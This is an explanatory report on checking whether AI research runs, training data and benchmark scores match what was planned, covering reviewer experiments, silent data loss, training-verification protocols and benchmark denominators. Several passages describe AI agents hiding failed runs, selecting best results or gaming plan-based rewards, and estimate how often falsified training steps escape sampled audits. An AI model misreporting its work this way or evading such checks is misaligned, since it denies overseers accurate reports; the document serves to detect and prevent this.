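The disappearance of failed runs is one of six ways in which, according to Waks and Glocker, a study can drift from its plan:

- The plan leaves a choice open, such as how to split the data, and the agent makes it after seeing the data.
- A person approves one version of the plan, but a later edit or program causes a different version to run.
- A change that affects the science, such as a new batch size, passes as routine engineering.
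- Runs that failed, timed out or never started drop out of the denominator, or retries count as new successes.
- The claim goes beyond the evidence, as when a benchmark result becomes a statement about patients.
- Nobody can rebuild the study from its files, because some of it exists only in a private chat or an agent's memory.

An experiment tested which faults a reviewer could detect from a finished study. It used eight small study packages written for the test and a copy of each with one fault added. Eighteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged each of the 16 packages separately, without seeing the approved plan. Each model could report a defect, call the package clean or abstain.

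| Fault in the altered package | Judges who flagged it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the approved and executed versions disagree | 18 |
| Compared methods had different seeds, budgets or stopping rules | 17 |
| Claim about outside settings rests only on internal evidence | 17 |
| List of files for rebuilding the study is incomplete | 17 |
| Executed job differs materially from the approved one | 16 |
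| Hash of a result file doesn't match its recorded value | 16 |
| No statement of how the data were split and grouped | 2 |
| A required file of results is missing | 1 |

The first six faults leave a contradiction or a visible defect in the package, and nearly every judge found them. The last two only leave something missing, and for these the judges gave no verdict 33 times out of 36, because they abstained or failed to return a usable answer. No judge called any altered package clean.

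The judges may have been more cautious than a human reviewer would be. They were instructed not to treat missing evidence as evidence of a defect, and to abstain if they lacked information. But the same instructions listed an undeclared data split and a missing required file among the defects to look for. This conflict may partly explain the low scores on those two defects. The judges also abstained on 63 of the 144 occasions when they saw a clean package, so treating every abstention as a reason to ask for the plan would lead to many requests about clean packages.

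A simple program that had the approved plan caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms on the clean packages. It also had a rule written for each fault, so it was doing an easier task with more information. Waks and Glocker say their experiment can't separate the benefit of the plan from that of the rules. They propose a fairer test in which all the checkers get the same facts, but haven't run it. They also wrote the packages and the faults, and they describe the 288 judgments as repeated tests of eight pairs, not independent cases.

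Their theoretical argument is stronger than the experiment. If a folder holds the results of 20 runs, the study is complete under a plan for 20 runs but is missing four under a plan for 24. The folder is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who sees only the folder must treat them the same way and will be wrong about one of them.

Deciding by chance doesn't help. If the reviewer rejects the folder with probability *p*, it wrongly rejects the complete study with probability *p* and wrongly accepts the incomplete one with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates always add to 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. A more capable model would face the same limit, because the folder doesn't contain the fact that distinguishes the two studies.

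The argument applies fully only when the two folders are identical. A missing run often leaves traces that an attentive reviewer can follow up, such as seeds numbered from 1 to 12 with 4 and 9 absent. A reviewer can also check an exaggerated claim against the weak evidence for it, because both are in the same package.

A conclusion can be false even when the run matches the plan perfectly. In Kim's study, 15 of the 16 agents named the same material as the best in the database. The database entry for that material lacked some of the ions in the real compound, and the empty space they left made the material appear to hold more gas. One agent repeated the calculation with a new random seed, got nearly the same number and passed every check that Kim enforced.

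### What logs and code add

Most readers of a paper have neither the plan nor the log. Luo and colleagues measured how much the log and code affect an AI model's review of the work. They looked for four flaws: choosing unsuitably easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing a measure of performance, and reporting the attempt with the best test result. For each flaw they assembled 200 projects from the two research systems they had studied, half with the flaw and half without. Where a flaw was rare or absent, they inserted it by hand, for example by changing the code to include the test data in the training data and altering the logs to match.

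Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, judged the projects under two conditions. In the first, it had the paper, a description of the task and rules about what to look for. In the second, it also had the logs and the code.

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Flaws caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitably easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
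| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measure | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Best test result selected | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the model did about as well as guessing, which would be right half the time. Adding the logs and code clearly helped, but the experiment can't show which mattered more because the model received both together.

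Selecting the best test result is the closest of the four flaws to a hidden reduction, since it leaves the other attempts out of the report. The model also missed this flaw more often than the others, in a third of cases. The four flaws didn't include undisclosed use of part of a dataset, although Luo and colleagues had found it in the same systems by inspecting their code. The figures therefore support asking for logs and code, but don't show how many cuts in data a reviewer would catch.

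False alarms are a more serious problem in ordinary use, where fewer than half of all projects are likely to have a given flaw. If 10 projects in 100 had it, the model would, at the overall rates, flag about eight of those 10 and 27 of the other 90. Fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct, so each warning is a reason to check the records before concluding that anyone is at fault.

Newer systems seem to do better. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) used one agent to search a run's record for violations of research integrity and a second, built on a different developer's model, to check each suspected violation. Ordinary software made sure that the first agent covered the whole record. They tested the system on 60 runs, averaging nearly 800 steps, that 17 experts had annotated. 87.1% of the violations it reported matched one that an expert had marked, and it found 83.3%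 of the violations the experts had marked.

These results aren't directly comparable with those of Luo and colleagues, because Siow and colleagues counted individual violations, and a single run could have many. When they applied the system to 300 other runs, it reported at least one violation in 299. With so few apparently clean runs, the false-alarm rate on honest work is hard to judge.

The format of the record may matter too. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested how accurately coding agents could check claims using the records of three research systems. The agents were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's own records, which were structured for this purpose, than with those of the other two systems, one of which had left an unsorted folder of logs, code, data and figures. DiscoveryAgent's developers ran the comparison, so it needs independent confirmation, but it fits the case for giving every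 run the same log fields.

### How many runs to inspect

A program can quickly compare identifiers, hashes and counts for every run. Reading the code and the output closely takes much longer, so a reviewer may have time for only a sample. The sample should be random, and its size determines how likely it is to include a cut.

Suppose an agent made hidden cuts in 10 of 200 runs and the reviewer inspects 30 at random, leaving 170 uninspected. The chance that the first of the 10 is among those 170 is 170/200. If it is, the chance for the second is 169/199, and so on for all ten:

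170/200 × 169/199 × … × 161/191 ≈ 0.19.

The sample therefore includes at least one run with a cut about 81% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% takes 51 inspections. In general, if *K* of *N* runs have cuts, the chance that a random sample of *n* runs misses them all is C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

Rare cuts are much harder to find. If only two of the 200 runs have cuts, a sample of 30 includes at least one of them only 28% of the time. A reviewer who finds no cuts in the sample also can't confidently rule out cuts in as many as 17 runs, because a sample of 30 would miss all 17 more than 5% of the time.

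These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every cut in the runs inspected. If the reviewer recognises 78% of them, as the model did with the four flaws in Luo and colleagues' experiment, the chance of finding at least one of the 10 falls from 81% to about 72%.

Cuts may also cluster. Suppose the 200 runs consist of ten methods with 20 seeds each. Three random runs from every method give the same total of 30. If all 10 cuts affect one method, this sample includes at least one of them about 89% of the time. If each method has one cut, the figure is 80%, almost the same as for a simple random sample. Sampling every method equally can therefore raise the chance of finding a cut considerably, and lowers it very little when the cuts are evenly spread.

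The reviewer should draw the sample from the expected-run list, because the log omits runs that never started, and should wait until the work is finished, so that nobody can predict which runs will be checked. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) shows how easily the people under review can influence the choice. Its AI auditors had a limited budget and used the authors' statements to decide what to run. In one comparison, the auditors had a complete checklist from the authors in three audits, and in all three they cited it as the reason for not rerunning the experiments. This may be a sensible way to save money, but it lets authors predict which work will be checked least.

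### Whether fixed plans stifle research

Researchers often choose their next step based on what they have just found, and an agent following a fixed list of steps couldn't do this. Waks and Glocker therefore propose that a developer fix the rules for adapting, but not the steps themselves. The plan can specify which decisions the agent may base on its results, what range of options it may search, when it may stop and how the expected-run list may grow or shrink. To go beyond these limits, an agent needs a new approval, or it can continue with the work marked as exploratory and make a weaker claim. Their software enforces only a small part of this, mainly the rules about attempts and retries.

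Other researchers have worked in a similar way. Kim's sealed plan included a second wave of four agents, to be launched only if the main comparison gave a *p* value between 0.05 and 0.25. (A *p* value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.) The value was 1.0, so the second wave never ran. In *LoopTitan*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) published the record of 482 runs in 12 studies of a language model design that reuses some of its layers. They had registered their predictions in advance and kept the failed hypotheses in the record. The team still explored a lot, although nobody knows what it would have tried without registering predictions and keeping this record.

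Kim's study offers some indirect evidence about whether enforcing checks reduces exploration. Eight of his agents had to pass seven checks, and the other eight received the same advice without enforcement. All eight checked agents recalculated their main result from their saved files before reporting it, while only one unchecked agent did. But Kim counted 10 instances of exploratory behaviour, such as testing an explanation or modifying a material, among the checked agents and 17 among the others. With so few agents, that difference (*p* = 0.14) does not settle whether the checks reduced exploration.

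The checked agents also built only 46 modified materials, while the unchecked agents built 2,207, though a single agent's project accounts for most of those 2,207. Twelve of the 16 agents stopped because they reached their spending limit, so money spent on checking came out of the same budget as exploration. All the agents worked under the same fixed protocol, so the comparison is about enforced checks, not plans as such.

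The objection is most convincing for quick trials that nobody will cite. A developer who wants to know whether an idea works can reasonably try it without a plan, as long as any number later reported comes from a planned run. For longer projects, a badly designed reward may do more harm than the plan. An agent that earns credit for keeping to its plan has a reason to propose a narrow study that can hardly fail. Waks and Glocker raise this problem and suggest setting a demanding task in advance, recording everything the agent abandons, and judging the scientific value of the work separately from whether the agent followed its plan. They haven't yet tested whether this is enough.

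## Checking how much training data was used

A plan may call for 50,000 training examples, but a model learns only from the data it receives. Before the data reaches the model, programs filter the examples, shorten long documents, shuffle the data and group it into batches. If one of these programs loses data, training usually continues without an error message.

Developers judge a run largely by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training examples and should fall as it learns. A falling loss shows only that the model is learning from whatever data it receives. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which training software loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the rows and columns of some weight matrices swapped. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell, and the run passed the paper's checks for stable training. A run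 that has lost nine-tenths of its data can look healthier than this one did.

### Where data disappears

Most losses leave a trace, provided the run log holds the right count:

| Point of loss | Example | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | A rule against duplicates also removes short answers | Row counts before and after each filter, and the rejected rows |
| Missing file | The loader opens eight of a dataset's ten files (shards) | List of files opened, with the rows in each |
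| Truncated document | A 10,000-token document loses everything after token 2,000 | Token counts before and after, and many documents of exactly the maximum length |
| Dropped final batch | 950 examples in batches of 500 leave 450 unused | Examples processed per pass, against the size of the dataset |
| Restart from a checkpoint | The resumed run begins again at the first example | Identifiers that repeat after the restart, and others that never appear |
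| Sampling weight | Safety data makes up 1% of the mix instead of 10% | Examples drawn from each source |
| Debugging limit | The loader stops after 1,000 rows | The setting itself, and a suspiciously round row count |

Filters are the hardest of these to judge because they are meant to remove data. If a count shows that a filter rejected 12% of the rows, a reviewer has to check the plan to see whether that share was expected, and read some of the rejected rows to see whether they should have been removed.

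Dropping the last, incomplete batch is normally harmless. With 50,050 examples in batches of 100, training skips 50 examples per pass, and if the software reshuffles the data each time, it skips a different 50. The loss becomes serious when the batch is large relative to the dataset, as in the table.

A restart can leave out far more data. Suppose a run should pass once through 50,000 examples in 500 steps (updates of the weights) and crashes after step 300. If the data loader starts again from the beginning, the remaining 200 steps repeat the first 20,000 examples, and the last 20,000 never reach the model. Wen and colleagues found five faults in which a resumed run differed from its saved state, none of which raised an error. One of the five was a lost data position.

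If a sampling weight is wrong, every file still loads and the total number of examples looks right. For example, if a run draws a million examples and safety data has a weight of 1% instead of 10%, the model is trained on 10,000 safety examples instead of 100,000, and other data makes up the difference.

Counting examples also misses data lost inside them, such as tokens cut by truncation or left out of the loss mask, which selects the tokens the model learns to predict. Wen and colleagues found that a mask for GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token marking the end of a reply, so training didn't teach the model to stop. Every conversation was present, and the training loss fell as usual. A careful log therefore records the number of tokens and unmasked tokens as well as the number of examples.

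### Same steps, a tenth of the data

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model for safety by training it further on examples of how to handle dangerous requests. The plan calls for three passes over 50,000 examples in batches of 100, which means processing 150,000 examples in 1,500 steps. The developer sets the step count to 1,500, but a forgotten limit lets only 5,000 examples load. When the loader reaches the end of the data, it starts again from the beginning.

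| Measure | Plan | Actual run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Examples processed, counting repeats | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Times the model sees each example | 3 | 30 |
| Distinct examples | 50,000 | 5,000 |

If the two sets have examples of similar length, the compute is also the same, so an estimate from processor hours would not reveal the problem. If the developer had specified three passes instead of 1,500 steps, the run would have ended after 150 steps and someone would probably have noticed. Some software also displays the number of passes, but this helps only if the software calculates that number from the data it loaded, because dividing by the planned size would give 3.

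The dependable way to check how much data was used is to count the distinct identifiers of the examples delivered in training. Each identifier should come from the source file or from a hash of the example's content. If the loader instead numbers examples as it delivers them, 5,000 examples delivered 30 times get 150,000 different numbers. Hashing counts exact duplicates as one example, so a reviewer who uses hashes should compare the result with the number of distinct hashes in the source file.

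The count should also be made just before the data enters the model. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced a fault that made the Pixtral model's input software return only the first item of each batch. In the example above, that fault would have left the model at most 1,500 examples to learn from, but a count at the loader would still have shown all 50,000.

A correct training run can leave some examples unused. Some software draws each example at random from the full set, regardless of which it has already used. After 150,000 such draws from 50,000 examples, about *e*⁻³ of the examples, or 5%, will not have been drawn, so a correct run should use roughly 47,500 distinct examples.

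### Automated checks during training

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, which checks whether a training run breaks rules learned from programs known to work, such as a software library's official examples. One rule is that the step that updates the model must change its weights. The rule relevant to the Pixtral fault was that a processor should return as many items as it receives. TrainCheck had learned this rule from an example for a different model.

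They tested it on 20 real errors that had produced no error message, and it detected 18 of them within one training step of the fault taking effect. Methods based on unusual changes in loss or accuracy detected only two. The researchers chose errors they could reproduce, so the 90% detection rate isn't an estimate for silent errors in general, but 14 of the 20 came from outside the study that had guided the design.

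Only three of the 20 clearly reduced how much data, or how many different examples, the model saw. TrainCheck caught the Pixtral fault and one in which several loading processes shared a random seed and fetched identical data. It missed the third, in which a program miscalculated the total number of steps and stopped early, because every step that ran was correct and no rule was broken. TrainCheck would probably pass the 5,000-example run for the same reason. Catching the miscalculation would require comparing the calculated number of steps with the number the user intended.

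Plumbline, which Wen and colleagues built at Amazon, compares each part of training with an independent reference. Its data check passes every row of three standard datasets through the training software and requires the tokens and masks to match those produced by the model's official files. The check needs no training, so it can be done before a run starts. Across three training programs and five models, Plumbline found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed whole-run checks.

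Twelve of the 61 were differences in tokens or masks, and 11 of those were silent. So faults that can lose data inside an example seem fairly common when software first supports a new model. But Plumbline's data check uses its own standard datasets, so it can find faults in the software but can't detect whether a team later uses that software to train on only a tenth of its own file.

### What less data does to a result

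The simplest effect is a worse model, which makes 50,000 examples of safety training look less effective than they are.

A model that sees the same 5,000 examples 30 times may also memorise them instead of learning the general pattern. It may then refuse the dangerous requests in its training data but comply when they are reworded. A reviewer can look for this by comparing the loss on training examples with the loss on examples held out of training. A wide gap suggests memorisation. However, if the test questions resemble the 5,000 examples that loaded, the reduction in data could raise the test score.

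If two methods are trained on the same reduced dataset, the comparison between them is fair at that size but may not hold at the planned size. Suppose method A scores 70% with 5,000 examples and 72% with the planned 50,000, while method B goes from 68% to 73%. B is better at the planned size, but someone who trained both methods on only 5,000 examples would recommend A.

More data is not always better. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and people tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset. Taking the first 5,000 rows of a file involves no such care, and those rows may cover only one topic, like the questions in the anatomy test. The result also means that a reviewer can't infer the amount of training data from a model's quality, since a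 model can score well even after a large cut.

### Testing a developer's claim from outside

An auditor who doesn't trust the developer's log could repeat the whole training run, but that would cost as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a cheaper protocol. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. These checkpoints divide training into segments. The auditor then takes the following steps:

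1. Confirm that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
2. Hash the dataset and use the hash to calculate a random seed. This seed fixes the model's starting weights, the order of the data and which examples the developer must hold out.
3. Confirm that the first checkpoint has those starting weights, and reject the claim if it doesn't.
4. In each segment, take a random sample of the data, for example 1%, and measure the model's loss on it before and after the segment. Use these losses to test whether the model saw the data in the stated order and to estimate how much it could have skipped. Also look for sudden jumps in the held-out loss or in the weights.
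5. List every suspicious segment, and add some at random.
6. Retrain the listed segments and check that the resulting weights are close to the developer's. They won't be identical, because processors introduce small random differences.

The seed prevents a developer from inventing a convenient dataset after training. Changing a single bit of the data changes the seed and therefore the training order, which would no longer match the checkpoints.

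With 1% samples, the new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Retraining segments takes additional compute, in proportion to how many the auditor chooses.

Choi and colleagues estimate omissions using the fact that language models temporarily do better on examples they have just trained on. For each example, the auditor measures how much the model's loss improved over the segment, compared with the average for held-out examples. Examples that the model trained on should show a clear improvement, while any that the developer secretly skipped should look like the held-out ones.

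The auditor sets a threshold so that a small share *q* of held-out examples, say 10%, show less improvement than it. Let *f* be the share of truly trained examples below the same threshold, and *κ* the share of the segment's data that the developer skipped. Among all the examples that the developer claims to have used, the share below the threshold is

(1 − *κ*) × *f* + *κ* × *q*.

Dividing this by *q* gives a quantity called *λ*:

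*λ* = *κ* + (1 − *κ*) × *f*/*q*.

Since the last term can't be negative, *λ* is at least as large as *κ*. The auditor can measure *λ* without knowing *κ* or *f*, so it gives an upper limit on how much the developer skipped. Suppose *q* is 10% and *f* is 0.5%. For a given segment, *λ* is then 5% if the developer skipped no data, 52.5% if it skipped half, and 90.5% if it skipped nine-tenths.

A low *λ* rules out large omissions from the segment, but a high *λ* doesn't prove that any data was omitted. If the model has barely memorized the data it was just trained on, *f* might be 8%, and *λ* would be 80% even with no omissions. The auditor has to retrain the segment to find out whether data was omitted.

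### How small an omission the test can miss

Choi and colleagues simulated cuts of 5%, 50% and 95% in the training of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. The test consistently distinguished the honest segments from the cut ones, even at 5%, the smallest cut they tried. For an honestly trained model with a billion parameters and 5,000 steps between checkpoints, *λ* was about 5%, so the test alone couldn't have ruled out an omission of that size. It worked poorly on a 70-million-parameter model, which memorised too little. The effect also seems to weaken towards the end of training, when developers usually make the updates smaller.

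A cut of a few percent can matter a lot if it isn't random. If safety examples make up 2% of a dataset, a developer could skip all of them and the cut would still be smaller than any tested in the experiment. An auditor could run the test on the safety examples alone, where the omission would be 100%, though Choi and colleagues don't report trying this.

The protocol would also need adjusting for the 50,000-example run. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so the auditor would check the first checkpoint against that model instead of random weights. The protocol also needs at least two checkpoints per pass, which here means one every 250 steps. Each segment then covers 25,000 claimed examples, and a 1% sample contains only 250. With the values of *q* and *f* above, about one sampled example would fall below the threshold in an honest segment and between two and three after a 5% cut,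 a difference too small to rely on. Testing all 25,000 would be practical for a run this small. The accidental cut to 5,000 examples should be obvious even from the 250-example sample, because about 23 would fall below the threshold.

Repeated passes over the same data complicate this a little. Choi and colleagues saw the same memory effect in a GPT-2 run with two passes, but warn that models trained on less data for many passes may need a modified test. Their protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, now an important part of training, because the model learns from its own attempts and nobody knows that data in advance. They present their tests as a first proposal that others should try to break, not as a proof.

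### Newer methods

The protocol requires a developer to hand over its data, weights and code. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that this could expose trade secrets and create security risks, and calls for more robust methods.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that produces evidence on the developer's machines during training. For every update, the software records a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the model's weights and other training state before and after. It signs each record and links it to the previous one. It also repeats about 1% of the updates to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. An outsider can check the chain of records without learning the training method, and can ask whether a given example was part of training.

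In their tests, this detected sequences that a developer had removed, added or swapped, with near certainty once the changes were large enough to matter for data poisoning (planting examples to corrupt a model). In the largest run, which trained a model with two billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Earlier cryptographic proofs were far slower. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters.

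The software detects widespread cuts well because it repeats a random sample of the updates. Leaving the fingerprints aside, if it repeats each update with a probability of 1%, the chance of missing all *k* false updates is 0.99^*k*. A developer who falsified all 1,500 steps of the fine-tuning run would have about a 3 in 10 million chance of going undetected, but one who falsified 100 steps would have a 37% chance.

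Detecting an accidental cut wouldn't depend on chance, because the chain records the data that the software actually used. Anyone who checked the chain for the missing 45,000 examples would find that they weren't there.

Liu and Sharma found that their system detected tampering more often than the method of Choi and colleagues, which did badly on added data. The comparison seems to cover only the statistical test from that method. Choi and colleagues had already reported that this test can't detect additions, and their full protocol uses retraining to detect them.

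The fast version of the new system has its own weakness, because its signing program runs on the developer's computer. The program is disguised in a way meant to resist tampering, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter it. This assumption may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, one of their intended uses, but it would be harder to defend for a large company with a strong motive to cheat. The experiments also used only one or two processors at a time, far fewer than the largest training runs use.

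Someone who can only query the finished model has fewer options. One is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a particular text was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that these guesses aren't proof. To know how often the method wrongly identifies a text as training data, a tester would need a comparable model that hadn't trained on the text, and testers can rarely get one for large commercial models.

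The same paper defends three alternatives: getting the model to reproduce identifiable training text, watermarking the data, and planting canaries. A canary is a random string that the data's owner picks from many equally likely ones and inserts into the data. If the model assigns a much higher probability to the chosen string than to the others, it almost certainly trained on that string.

A supplier could also use canaries to estimate roughly how much of the data was cut. If it hid 100 canaries at random among the 50,000 examples, a model trained on only 5,000 of those examples would have been trained on about ten canaries. But a model may not recognise every canary it was trained on, so the supplier would first need to know how many a fully trained model recognises.

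### What the EU's public summaries reveal

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary gives the size of each type of data "within broad ranges", and the level of detail takes account of providers' trade secrets.

Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* lists three size bands that providers can report for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range, so a cut from 5 trillion tokens to 500 billion wouldn't change the provider's answer, though a cut from 50 trillion to 5 trillion would. A tenfold cut moves a model to a lower band only if the planned amount was between 1 and 10 billion tokens or between 10 and 100 trillion.

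The bands are too wide to show a cut to a fine-tuning set. At 500 tokens per example, 50,000 examples come to 25 million tokens, and the cut removes 22.5 million of them. A model already trained on trillions of tokens would stay in the same band.

Even a cut that crosses a boundary between bands appears in the summary only if the provider knows about it and reports it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, writes that the Commission won't audit the content, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel. A provider that filled in the form from its plan, unaware that only a tenth of the data had loaded, would report the wrong band.

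## Checking which test items and runs were counted

Missing test items can make a published score misleading, even if the developer trained the model on every planned example. A forgotten limit can remove items before the test starts. Others are lost later because a connection fails, time runs out or the software can't read an answer, and the evaluation harness may then divide by only the number of items left.

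A reviewer can catch this by accounting for every benchmark item, just as they would for every run on a list of expected runs. Each item is solved, failed or missing a valid result, and each missing result needs an explanation.

### How items drop out

| What happened to the item | Effect on the score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or lost connection | Some harnesses drop the item, others mark it wrong | Compare the number of scored items with the benchmark's size, and count the errors in the log |
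| Timeout | Usually a failure, but the item vanishes if the software treats it as an error | List the items that timed out and see whether they are harder than the rest |
| Unreadable answer | The item drops out or counts as wrong, even if the answer was right | Read a sample of these answers, separately for each model |
| Refusal | Depends on the scoring rule | Count refusals separately, and calculate the score with and without them |
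| Faulty item | The tester removes it | Get the names of the removed items and the rule for removing them |
| Failed run replaced by a retry | The denominator stays the same, but the model gets extra chances | Count the attempts per item, and recalculate the score from the first valid attempt |

Keeping crashed items in the denominator doesn't guarantee a sound score. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a results page from Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks, reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems, solving one of 48. Connection errors or timeouts affected eight of the 48, and Epoch AI sent those eight straight to scoring, where such items generally count as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, its score would have been nearly 19%. The published margin of error, 2 points either way, doesn't account for failed connections.

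For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI retried each failed problem at least ten times, then marked the three that still failed as wrong. The model scored 19%, and would have scored 25% if it had solved those three. The company hosting DeepSeek-V3.2 had a very high error rate, so Epoch AI randomly chose 100 problems from the easier tiers and retried each one until it finished. The smaller sample made the score less precise, but connection faults no longer affected which problems counted.

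How errors should be treated depends on what the test is for. When Epoch AI compared companies that host models, it retried each item up to three times and counted any remaining error as a failure, which makes sense when the test is meant to measure the host's reliability too. For its ordinary model scores, Epoch AI resolves errors before publishing, except in extreme cases.

Unreadable answers distort comparisons when they affect one model more than another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives an example from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. When OpenAI used a language model instead of a fixed text pattern to find the chosen letter in each answer, GPT-4o's score rose from about 46% to 54%, while GPT-4.1's changed by less than one point. OpenAI's results table still lists GPT-4o at 46.0%, apparently the score from the text pattern, against 66.3% for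 GPT-4.1. If the language model were used for both, the gap would be about 12 points instead of 20.

*What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several such losses. The researchers studied agents that research a question at length and then write a report. Each agent worked for one of two versions of a user who differed in a single fact, such as age or home city, and the researchers measured whether the reports differed accordingly. An early version of their software lost 202 of 424 replies because of badly formatted quotation marks. Another fault dropped the tool calls of Claude models, which invalidated all eight Claude runs in an earlier study. Counting the valid runs for each model would show that no Claude runs were left, whereas eight missing runs might look minor in an overall total.

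In the same project, evaluators scored two nearly identical refusals differently. When asked for health advice, Grok told both versions of a user to see a doctor. The evaluators recorded one reply as advice that favoured neither version. They found no advice in the other and recorded the result as unknown, so the pair dropped out of the average.

In a test of ability, a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. It scores 30% on all the questions and 75% on those it answered, but if it knew the answers to all the questions it refused, it could have scored 90%. A report that gives only one of these numbers should also give the number of refusals.

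Retries can raise a score without changing the number of items counted. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each item and the tester reruns every failure once, the expected score rises from 60% to 84% (1 − 0.4²). Liu and colleagues avoided this by never repeating a run because of its content. They counted the first attempt that ran properly and produced at least a search, a draft or a report, and their software selected it using only the recorded error codes.

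A tester can also introduce bias by choosing which models to rerun. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a faulty problem in Tier 4, corrected it, and reran it only for models that had scored over 10%. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem and gained a point each. Models that scored 10% or less were not rerun, though one problem out of 48 could have added only about two percentage points to their scores.

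### OpenAI's 477 of 500 problems

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that human reviewers selected from SWE-bench as fair tests. When OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 on it, 23 problems wouldn't run on the company's systems, so the score covers the other 477. OpenAI also used a fixed subset of 477 for GPT-5, and Epoch AI gives the same number for OpenAI's earlier o3 and o4-mini models.

Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477, a score of 70.0%. If it would have failed all 23 missing problems, its score on the full benchmark is 334/500, or 66.8%. If it would have solved them all, the score is 357/500, or 71.4%. These are worst-case bounds. In general, if a model solves *k* of the *n* items counted and the benchmark has *N*, its full score lies between

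*k*/*N* and (*k* + *N* − *n*)/*N*.

The range is as wide as the missing share of the benchmark, here 4.6 points. It holds whatever the results on the missing items would have been, as long as the harness marked the counted ones correctly.

| Model | Score on 477 | If it fails the other 23 | If it solves the other 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with 334 solved | 70.0% | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
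| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |

A rival model that scored 74% on all 500 problems would be below GPT-5's published score but within the range of GPT-5's possible scores on the full benchmark, so we couldn't tell from the two scores alone which model did better on all 500.

The extremes are unlikely, though. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a similar cut, from 500 problems to 484, for reasons such as tests that need internet access. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solves all 484 and none of the other 16. But models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run on another leaderboard. Leaving out the 16 would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on that leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

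Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fixed the rest and used all 500 for later models. So a developer that can't run a problem on its infrastructure may have a good reason to leave it out of one test, but not necessarily out of every later one.

OpenAI disclosed how many problems were missing from GPT-4.1's evaluation, named each one, explained why, and gave the lower score of 52.1%, so the omission was not a hidden reduction. Most reports disclose less. However, the summary near the top of the page gives only 54.6%, which people are likely to copy.

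A reader who has the names of the 23 missing problems can look up how hard they were. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it also published difficulty ratings, which estimated that 196 problems would take a person under 15 minutes and 45 would take over an hour. If all 23 missing problems came from the hardest 45, the cut would have removed more than half of that group.

A percentage can also be a clue to an undisclosed denominator. GPT-5's 74.9% can't come from a single run on 500 items, because each solved item adds 0.2 points. It can't come from a single run on 477 items either, because 357 solved gives 74.8% and 358 gives 75.1%. OpenAI may therefore have averaged several runs. A score can also match the wrong denominator. GPT-4.1's 54.6% equals 273 out of 500, although OpenAI used 477 items. A mismatch is a reason to ask how many items and runs the score covers.

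### When the hard items disappear

Items lost to timeouts are rarely a random sample, because hard problems tend to take longer.

Suppose a benchmark has 300 easy items, of which a model solves 90%, and 200 hard items, of which it solves 20%. The model solves 270 easy items and 40 hard ones, so it scores 310/500, or 62%. If 100 of the hard items time out and are left out of the total, and the model still solves 20% of the remaining hard items, it scores 290/400, or 72.5%. Its score rises by 10.5 points even though it solves 20 fewer items.

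Losing 100 items at random would have done little harm, because losing 60 easy items and 40 hard ones, in proportion to the full benchmark, leaves an expected score of 62%. The bias can also be larger than 10.5 points. If the model would have failed all 100 items that timed out, it keeps all 310 successes and scores 77.5%.

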